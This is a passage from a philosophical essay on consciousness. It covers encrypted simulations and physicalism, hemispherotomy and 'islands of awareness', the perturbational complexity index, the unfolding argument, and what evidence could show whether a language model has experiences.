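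This might be a sensible rule for what Alice should expect before she uploads herself. It is harder to accept as an account of whether an experience occurs, because the answer seems to depend on what she knows. If she had once memorized the private key, the same computer doing the same things might produce an experience.

### Looking up the key in the past

An observer who knew the whole history of the universe could find the moment when someone created the key. Taylor answers with locality in time: if experience can depend directly only on the present and the recent past, the creation of the key long ago can't determine what the experience is. She adds that the encrypted computation could in principle have started from a random state, in which case there never was an original key.

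This reply is about what fixes the experience. If the machine's present state fits only one key, the past isn't needed to fix the content and would only make it easier to read. For the four-bit cipher, history might help fix the content. A phenomenal externalist like Dretske could say that 1010 represents nine because someone produced it by encrypting a nine. Taylor has to reject this, as do most people who think Swampman's lack of a past doesn't matter.

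One commenter on the post argues that the content might still be readable after the key is burnt. On some interpretations of quantum theory, information is never lost, so an observer who knew the exact state of the whole universe, including the smoke and light from the burnt key, could calculate backwards to a time when the key existed. If quantum computers can simulate physics efficiently, this calculation would count as efficient. Taylor replies that the traces might be very far away or inside a black hole, and that faraway traces can't affect a local mind. But the seventh step is about what someone could work out from the physical state of the whole universe, which includes the traces.

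Taylor's defense of the seventh step therefore seems to work only if information is lost or the encrypted mind arose by chance. Another commenter gives little weight to thought experiments about such unlikely states. Taylor agrees that the example is somewhat suspect but still thinks experience is local in time.

### Whether what is hard to compute can be physical

Taylor thinks the argument leaves three possibilities:

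- **Mind exceeds reality.** Nobody could efficiently work out the encrypted experience, even from complete knowledge of everything real.
- **Reality exceeds physics in computing power.** Our universe might run on something more powerful than any computer that can exist inside it. Similarly, we could simulate a simple world whose inhabitants used codes that they couldn't break but we could.
- **Reality exceeds physics in information.** Reality might contain high-level facts, such as facts about minds, that physicists leave out because those facts can in principle be reconstructed from particles.

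She finds the first the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems. She favours the view that either the second or the third is true, which means that strict physicalism is false.

She resists the first because something must produce our experiences. She asks where the enormous computation needed to get from the physical state to the experience would happen. A physicalist can answer that the encrypted computer produces the experience by running forwards, one ordinary step at a time, and that the enormous computation is needed only by an outsider who wants to describe the experience in another form. Likewise, a 600-digit number has its factors even if nothing ever computes them.

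Saying that no efficient method breaks an encryption scheme means that every general method becomes impractically slow as the keys get longer. But for any one computer with one key, a short program with that key written into it can decrypt the computation quickly. Nobody knows which program that is, so the difficulty lies in finding the right description of the machine, and the missing fact need not be about something outside physics.

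Several commenters on the post also doubted that efficiency could show what exists. J Bostock found the first possibility the most intuitive, seeing no obvious reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make the brain's contents easy to compute. Another commenter compared the case to a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks to someone, yet calculating the appearance from that state may be infeasible, and nobody concludes that rainbows involve something beyond physics. Taylor replied that a rainbow's appearance may not be hard to calculate in the relevant sense, but that if it is, rainbows raise the same problem.

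Adele Lopez suggested what seems the most useful comparison, which leaves consciousness out and considers a simulated robot that detects facts about its simulated surroundings. If a computer runs the robot in encrypted form, the robot's readings are as hard to recover as any experience. The same is true of the text of an encrypted email, and few people would say that the text isn't physical. Taylor replied in the comments that someone could deny that such hidden facts are real, but that it is harder to deny the reality of one's own beliefs. That is a fair reason to think the encrypted mind exists, but not to think that whatever exists must be easy to calculate.

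Taylor's argument therefore gives computationalists good reason to accept that a physical state could determine an experience that nobody could feasibly infer from that state. The case against physicalism also requires the premise that physical facts must make mental facts efficiently computable, which physicalists who define their view by supervenience never accepted.

### One process with two decryptions

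A commenter asked Taylor what would follow if one key showed a mind reporting that everything felt real, while another showed a barely conscious creature grunting at a noise. Taylor replied that almost all short keys would give noise. For example, a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Suppose that the encrypted record is a million bits long and that only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such records describes a coherent mind. If wrong keys give effectively random results, the chance that any of them reveals a second mind is at most

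2¹²⁸ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 / 2⁸⁷²,

which is negligible. Keys as long as the message are another matter, because with the four-bit method, some key turns any string into any other string of the same length. But the content then comes largely from the choice of key, just as the choice of labels makes a falling rock seem to run a program.

A second mind is unlikely to appear by accident, but someone could put one there deliberately. Wegloop and Vach (2020), in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, do this with the simple scheme that uses remainders. With the keys 3 and 5, four numbers are enough to hide any pair of bits:

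| Encrypted number | Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the key 3 and 0 when divided by the key 5. Each remainder correctly indicates whether both hidden bits are 1 under that key. Wegloop and Vach put nine such numbers through a small circuit and get −1,223,600,000, which also decrypts correctly under each key. They show that the method works for any two prime keys.

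They then imagine a program that responds to videos exactly as a certain person would, and argue as follows:

1. If two systems always give the same outputs for the same inputs, they have the same experiences.
2. The experience that a program produces depends only on the program and its input, not on how someone made the input.
3. One encrypted input can hide two videos. Under the first key it is a person asking "What is your name?", and under the second it is a cat playing with yarn.
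4. Encrypting the first video, running the encrypted program and decrypting the result gives the person's response to the question. By the first premise, this procedure produces the experience of being asked one's name.
5. For the same reason, the procedure with the second video and key produces the experience of watching the cat.
6. But the encrypted program does exactly the same thing in both procedures, so by the second premise it produces the same experience.
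7. Being asked one's name and watching a cat are different experiences, which is a contradiction.

Wegloop and Vach reject the first premise. They accept that simulations may have experiences, but claim that these would generally be unlike those of the person simulated. They also consider rejecting the second premise, which would mean that the history of the input matters. They say that simulating a particular experience would still be impossible, because nobody would know which of many identical inputs would produce it. This doesn't follow, because if history matters, the right input might be one that someone made by encrypting the first video with the first key.

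The contradiction also disappears if one process can produce two experiences, which is plausible here because the computer carries out two computations. Changing a 15 to a 10 changes the bit hidden under key 3 but not the bit hidden under key 5, so each hidden computation has its own dispositions. The case resembles one processor running two simulations at once, except that each number encodes one bit from each computation.

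Wegloop and Vach object that if a process produced every experience it could be interpreted as simulating, even a shaking box of sand would produce many experiences. With enough grains, someone could pick out details of their positions that match first a video and later a person's response. But these details match only one run, as with the falling rock, so a computationalist can exclude the sand and still count both encrypted computations.

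Wegloop and Vach agree with Taylor that how an encrypted input came about doesn't affect the experience. But their argument needs an input with two sensible decryptions, and it makes two assumptions that Taylor's doesn't. The first is that the same outward behaviour guarantees the same experience, whereas Taylor needs only that some programs are enough for consciousness. The second is that a single process can't have both experiences, whereas Taylor allows one physical state to go with several minds. Taylor's argument also needs the encryption to be secure, because otherwise an outsider could read off the experience. Wegloop and Vach's doesn't, and they say their encryption may not be secure.

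## What can be judged about experience from a snapshot

A researcher would struggle to judge from physical evidence alone whether Henry's tooth hurts, even though his brain isn't encrypted. Theories of experience disagree about which physical facts matter, and every way of examining a brain leaves some of those facts out.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose researchers can't talk to Henry or watch him, but have one of four kinds of evidence about his brain at 12:05. A still image shows the position and motion of every molecule at one instant. A short recording tracks every nerve impulse and every signal between neurons for one second, but doesn't show connections that carry no signal during that second. A perturbation test stimulates parts of the brain and records what follows. A full history describes how evolution, growth and learning produced his nervous system, but not what it is doing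 at 12:05.

For each view, the table shows whether that evidence would be enough to settle whether Henry has a toothache, assuming that the view is true and that the researchers know its details and can do any calculation, however long.

| View | Still image | Short recording | Response to perturbation | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-state identity | Yes, if an instant can contain the state | Yes, if the state is a pattern of activity | No, only a clue to the state | No |
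| Actual causal activity | No, because causes take time to act | Yes | No, only a check on what causes what | No |
| Dispositional functionalism | Yes, because it shows the idle wiring | No | Yes, with enough different tests | No |
| History-based externalism | No | No | No | Yes, together with the present state |
| Integrated information theory | Yes, if it includes the brain's surroundings | No | Yes, with enough tests of every part | No |

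For two of the views, a recording is worse than a still image. Dispositions depend on connections that may be idle, and only the image shows idle connections. Integrated information theory's exclusion rule also requires the image to extend past Henry's skull.

No laboratory can produce any of these records in full. Researchers use cruder records from scalp electrodes or scans of blood flow, and they learn which features of these go with experience mainly by asking people what they experienced. The hardest cases to judge are therefore those in which no one can report an experience.

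### Cortex that cannot report

Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy with hemispherotomy, an operation that cuts the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child wakes up and talks, using the other hemisphere. The disconnected hemisphere receives nothing from the senses, except sometimes from the nose, and can't move any part of the body.

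In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) asked whether experiences could occur in such a hemisphere. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. Their other two candidates are brains maintained outside the body and cerebral organoids, which are small brain-like structures grown from stem cells. In one experiment, scientists removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell functions for several hours. They saw activity at synapses but no organized activity across the brain, possibly because the preserving fluid contained a drug that inhibits neurons.

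People can have experiences while almost cut off from the world. Patients with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, may lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can look brain-dead. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralysed. But their cortex was still connected to the thalamus and brainstem, whereas hemispherotomy cuts those connections too.

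Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways in which these deeper structures might matter. The brainstem might merely put the cortex into the right condition. Something else, such as electrical stimulation, might then take its place, just as a cigarette can start a forest fire as well as lightning can. Alternatively, activity in the deeper structures might be part of what an experience consists of, in which case an isolated hemisphere can't have one. The question is how large the base of an experience is, and surgeons have removed some of the structures that might belong to it.

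Theories differ in what they predict about a disconnected hemisphere. Global workspace theorists would look for bursts of activity linking frontal and parietal circuits, both of which a whole hemisphere contains. Supporters of integrated information theory would expect a degree of consciousness that depends on the hemisphere's Φ. Externalists who think experience requires continuous interaction with the world would expect no consciousness. Finding experiences in the hemisphere would refute their view but not the historical externalism of someone like Dretske, because this cortex has the usual evolutionary history and spent years in a child's head.

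Bayne, Seth and Massimini later joined a team that recorded from such patients. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the electroencephalograms (EEGs) of ten children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children, and the temporal, parietal and occipital regions of one side in the other three. The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after the operation. They lay awake with 19 electrodes on their scalps, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist removed stretches with epileptic discharges, which left at least three minutes of ordinary activity in each recording.

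The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the EEG falls as the frequency rises:

power ∝ frequency^exponent

The exponent is negative. If it is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if it is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate more. Earlier studies had found that the exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia, and that it distinguishes these states from ketamine dreams, in which people are unresponsive but have experiences.

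In all ten children, the exponent in the disconnected cortex was more negative after surgery than before, and lower than on the connected side. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with those of 44 children without neurological abnormalities who had fallen asleep during a daytime recording. Values in the disconnected cortex fell between those of the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest. Values on the connected side were closest to those of wakefulness. So for months or years, the disconnected cortex had shown a pattern like deep sleep while the child was awake.

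The pattern differed slightly from that of normal sleep. It had no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates, and its slow waves were smaller and longer. Colombo and colleagues claim only that the findings are consistent with absent or reduced awareness. In a survey they cite, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time and some experience the rest of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss a small region that is more wakeful than the tissue around it.

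Scans of blood flow seem to give more reason to think the disconnected hemisphere could be conscious, which may be hopeful or alarming. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children. According to Colombo and colleagues, a computer classifier matched the activity in the disconnected hemisphere to that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, analysed scans of 26 people who had had the operation and 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream or remember. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres had little enough damage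 in these regions for the analysis. In those eight, activity in the regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. However, they lacked the usual opposition between this network and other areas, which tends to weaken when consciousness is impaired.

Bauer and colleagues regard activity in this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since Colombo and colleagues cite psychedelic states in which the network breaks down while people have vivid experiences. They also note that the network can persist in coma, deep sleep and anaesthesia. The EEG evidence therefore seems the better guide, and it suggests that most of these hemispheres have little or no experience most of the time. But both methods rely on a correlation found in people with connected brains, which may not hold in isolated tissue. It should hold if the thalamus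 matters only because it keeps the cortex out of slow waves, and might not if the thalamus matters in some other way.

### Stimulating the brain instead of watching it

EEGs and scans of resting people record whatever the brain happens to be doing. As *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) points out, similar activity can occur in conscious and unconscious conditions, so it may help to disturb the brain and see how it responds. The best-known test of this kind is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. It works like this:

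1. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse to one area of cortex. The researchers repeat the pulse, usually a hundred times or more, and average the responses.
2. About 60 electrodes record the response over roughly the next 300 milliseconds.
3. From these signals the researchers estimate which areas of cortex responded, and when. They make a table with a row for each area and a column for each moment, and enter 1 where the activity was significantly different from its level before the pulse and 0 elsewhere.
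4. An algorithm like those that compress computer files counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the table.
5. The researchers adjust the count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s. They generally test several sites and keep the highest score, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) explains.

Suppose there are only four areas and four moments. If every area responds with 0110, the table compresses to "0110, four times". If only one area responds, the table is mostly zeros and also compresses well. But if the areas respond with 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1100, the table barely compresses. A high score therefore requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place.

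The adjusted score is

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here *c* is the number of distinct patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *p* is the proportion of 1s. A random table with the same proportion of 1s would score about 1. For a table of 10,000 entries, a tenth of them 1s, *H* is about 0.47. The PCI is then 0.42 if the algorithm finds 150 distinct patterns and 0.23 if it finds 80.

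In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues calibrated the test on 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy and others had brain injuries. Across the group, the conditions were wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error, but the researchers had chosen that cutoff to fit these same people.

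Casarotto and colleagues then tested patients who couldn't communicate. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7%) scored above the cutoff. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no behavioural sign of awareness. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* reports that an earlier study found no overlap between the two groups, with vegetative patients scoring between 0.19 and 0.31 and minimally conscious patients between 0.32 and 0.49. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that the nine may be capable of experiences that their behaviour doesn't reveal. This may well be right, but nobody can check it in these patients.

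Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object to using the PCI on disconnected tissue because its cutoff comes from reports and behaviour, and an island of awareness has neither. They also doubt that a single number can measure consciousness, which seems to vary in several ways at once. Bayne and colleagues had anticipated the first objection with a comparison to thermometers. Physicists had to trust early thermometers before they understood heat, and grew more confident as different instruments agreed. The comparison supports using the PCI on a disconnected hemisphere, which grew in an ordinary head and resembles the brains in the benchmark. It gives much less support for using the PCI on an organoid, whose experiences, if any, might go with a quite different kind of activity.

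Bauer and colleagues recommend the PCI as the next test for isolated hemispheres. Bayne and colleagues note that the test's pulse could set off a seizure, since surgeons disconnected this tissue because it was prone to them.

The test is fairly well established in research but not in hospitals. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an international group of experts, uses it as the example of how a brain measure progresses from discovery to clinical use. The review lists several obstacles for TMS–EEG methods as a whole. Different ways of cleaning the recordings give different results, many patients take drugs that alter the response, and the brain reacts to the click of the coil and its tap on the scalp. Research on unresponsive patients has spread beyond Milan, where much of the early work took place. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the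 Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the index at a centre in Moscow, although two of the Milan researchers were among the paper's authors.

The PCI measures how a brain would respond to a pulse, but a brain that responds in a complex way is usually doing something complex already. The test's success may therefore not be evidence that experience depends on dispositions. Bayne and colleagues report that the complexity of undisturbed EEGs also tracks the loss of consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia, and *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) proposes a measure that needs no pulse. If such measures work as well as the PCI, stimulation may be only a convenient way to detect a kind of ongoing activity. The PCI also can't be used to judge an instant, because a hundred pulses take a few minutes and the score describes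 the brain's condition over that time.

### A stored program and a running one

Suppose a computer is simulating Henry's brain, including his toothache. At 12:05 an operator copies the computer's entire memory onto a disk and puts the disk in a drawer, while the original simulation keeps running. The disk contains every value the simulation had at that moment.

Almost nobody would say the disk has a toothache, but the reasons differ. If experience depends on actual causes, the disk has none because nothing is happening in it. A functionalist who relies on dispositions must also point out that the disk wouldn't respond to an offer of aspirin. It only contains a description of a system that would, just as a drawing of Block's Coke machine describes something that sells Coke. A paused computer with the file loaded is a harder case for this functionalist, because it would respond if someone restarted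 its clock. As with Sam's disabled planning region, the question is whether the computer already has the disposition or someone still has to give it one.

According to the brain-state identity theory, neither the disk nor the running simulation has a toothache if the relevant state is neural. Supporters of integrated information theory would examine the physical structure of the chips rather than the file, because the same hardware might have much the same causal structure while running a payroll program.

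The file is still better evidence than any image of a brain. An engineer can load it, offer the simulated Henry an aspirin and note what he does, then load it again and offer him coffee instead. Each test starts from exactly the same state, which is impossible with the real Henry. In practice, the tests could never be complete, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and each might get a different answer. The tests also raise an ethical problem, because if running the program is enough to produce a toothache, investigating the toothache this way means causing it again with every test.

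A snapshot stored as a file doesn't show whether anyone runs it, or at what speed. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth suggests that brains may depend on exact timing, continuous electrical fields and chemicals that diffuse freely, and that consciousness probably belongs only to living things. If timing matters, a fast run and a slow run of the same file could differ in experience, and examining the file wouldn't reveal the difference.

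A language model, for example, consists mainly of a file of numbers called weights, which developers fix during training. The weights are the same whether the model is answering a million people or nobody. They determine how it would respond to any text, so they bear on its dispositions. But someone who thinks experience requires actual causal activity would have to look at the computer while it was producing a particular conversation.

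### Identical reports from different networks

Researchers calibrated the perturbational complexity index (PCI) against people's reports of their experience. In 2019, Doerig and colleagues considered two systems that give the same reports but differ internally. They used this case to argue against theories that say consciousness depends on feedback within a network, mainly integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory.

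A network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without it. For example, a single unit can work as an alarm. Every second it receives a signal, on or off, together with its own previous output, and it switches on if either is on. Once triggered, it stays on. The unfolded version is a chain of three units of the same kind. The first unit receives the first signal, the second receives the second signal and the first unit's output, and the third receives the third signal and the second unit's output. The chain has no feedback, but after three seconds its output is the same as the alarm's for all eight possible sequences of signals.

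Larger networks need more copies. Unfolding a simulated brain that works in steps of a millisecond would take 60,000 copies of it for a one-minute experiment. That is wildly impractical, but it seems possible in principle, and the result would press the same buttons and say the same words as the original. The argument, as Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, present it, is roughly this:

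1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by what people report or do in experiments.
2. For any network with feedback, there could be one without feedback that behaves identically in those experiments.
3. According to the theories in question, the first may be conscious and the second is not.
4. No experiment could confirm this difference, because the behaviour is the same.
5. So these theories are either false or unscientific.

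Doerig and colleagues argue that causal structure theories of consciousness are false if the unfolded network's reports count as evidence of experience, and unscientific if they don't. They conclude that a scientific theory must describe consciousness by "what it does, and not how it does it". In 2021 they extended the argument into "hard criteria" for theories of consciousness, and in 2022 several of them answered their many critics.

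Usher and colleagues think the unfolding argument would also rule out functionalism, which Doerig and colleagues say they are defending. Functionalists care about inner states too, and a system that looked up every answer in a vast table could match Henry's behaviour without having the right inner states. By the argument's reasoning, a functionalist who denied that this system had a toothache would also be unscientific, which would leave only behaviourism.

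The first step does look too strict. A person who tests a theory on themselves has their own experience to go on, and neuroscientists routinely combine reports with evidence about the brain. Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories on people, whose brains are all full of feedback, and leaving very different systems until later. This protects integrated information theory as a hypothesis about people, but it doesn't help justify applying the theory to an unfolded network, where the only support would be its success with people.

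The argument is still a problem for anyone who judges a machine by its conversation, since one can't tell from reports alone what sort of network produced them. It isn't even clear how to classify current machines. A typical language model produces each word in one pass through its layers, with no feedback during the pass, but the word then becomes part of the input for the next pass. One could call this feedback in the algorithm rather than in the circuits. Usher and colleagues object that nobody has defined a general boundary between the algorithm and the circuits.

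### History as evidence

Dretske holds that a brain state's history is part of what makes it an experience. People who reject that idea may still need to know a system's history to judge whether it has experiences, just as a collector judging an old coin needs to know where such coins usually come from.

When Henry says that his tooth hurts, we believe him because of what leads people to say such things. Suppose that, when asked, people say they have a toothache 90% of the time if they have one and 1% of the time if they don't. Henry's report is then 90 times as likely if he has a toothache as if he doesn't, which makes it strong evidence. But suppose developers have trained a system to continue human conversations convincingly, and it would say "my tooth hurts" in 90% of suitable conversations whether or not it felt anything. The ratio is then 1, so its saying this is no evidence that it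 feels pain.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe this difficulty as a gaming problem. A system trained on enormous amounts of human writing can reproduce the signs of feeling that people find persuasive, because those signs are in the writing. This removes one way of finding out whether the system feels anything, but it is no reason to think that the system feels nothing. A denial is just as uninformative if developers have trained the system to deny having feelings.

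Seth adds that people are poor judges here because they see language as a mark of humanity and readily attribute other human qualities to anything that uses it well. For example, he notes that people say language models "hallucinate" when they state falsehoods, which implies that the models have experiences. He prefers "confabulate", which describes what people do when they make things up without realizing it.

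A tissue's history can also be evidence that it has experiences. Colombo and colleagues note that some of the arguments against conscious organoids don't apply to disconnected cortex because, unlike an organoid, it developed as part of a human brain in contact with a body and the outside world.

This is consistent with the view that exact duplicates have the same experiences. If a perfect copy of the trained system came together by chance, an internalist who knew that the two were duplicates would have to give the same verdict on both, although nobody had trained the copy to say anything. The training matters as evidence only because observers don't know which features of the present system to look for. If they could trace how the system produced the sentence about the toothache, and knew which inner causes amount to pain, they could ignore where the system came from.

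### What the bomb implies for assessing AI

Shiller's case of the bystander and the bomb counts against conscious AI mainly for someone who thinks that machines could be conscious only if running a program is enough for consciousness. It might seem to count against conscious AI more generally, because it is a problem for functionalists, who are the people most open to conscious machines. The commentary *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* calls this inference too quick, since the case is also a problem for some of functionalism's rivals.

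The practical advice is to look for theories that rely on actual causal activity, and to restate existing ones that way where possible. Most of these theories concern brains, and their supporters haven't had to decide whether, say, broadcasting information means that other systems receive it or only that they could. Someone assessing a language model does have to decide, because the answer may determine whether to examine one conversation or everything the model might have said.

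In a brain, actual activity is easier to study than dispositions. The difference is smaller for software, because an engineer with the memory image can restart the program with as many different inputs as time allows. An engineer can also log every number a model computes while it writes one sentence, which is a far more complete recording than anyone has made of a human brain. But researchers could use that log to determine whether the model had an experience only if someone could first specify which causal relations to look for.
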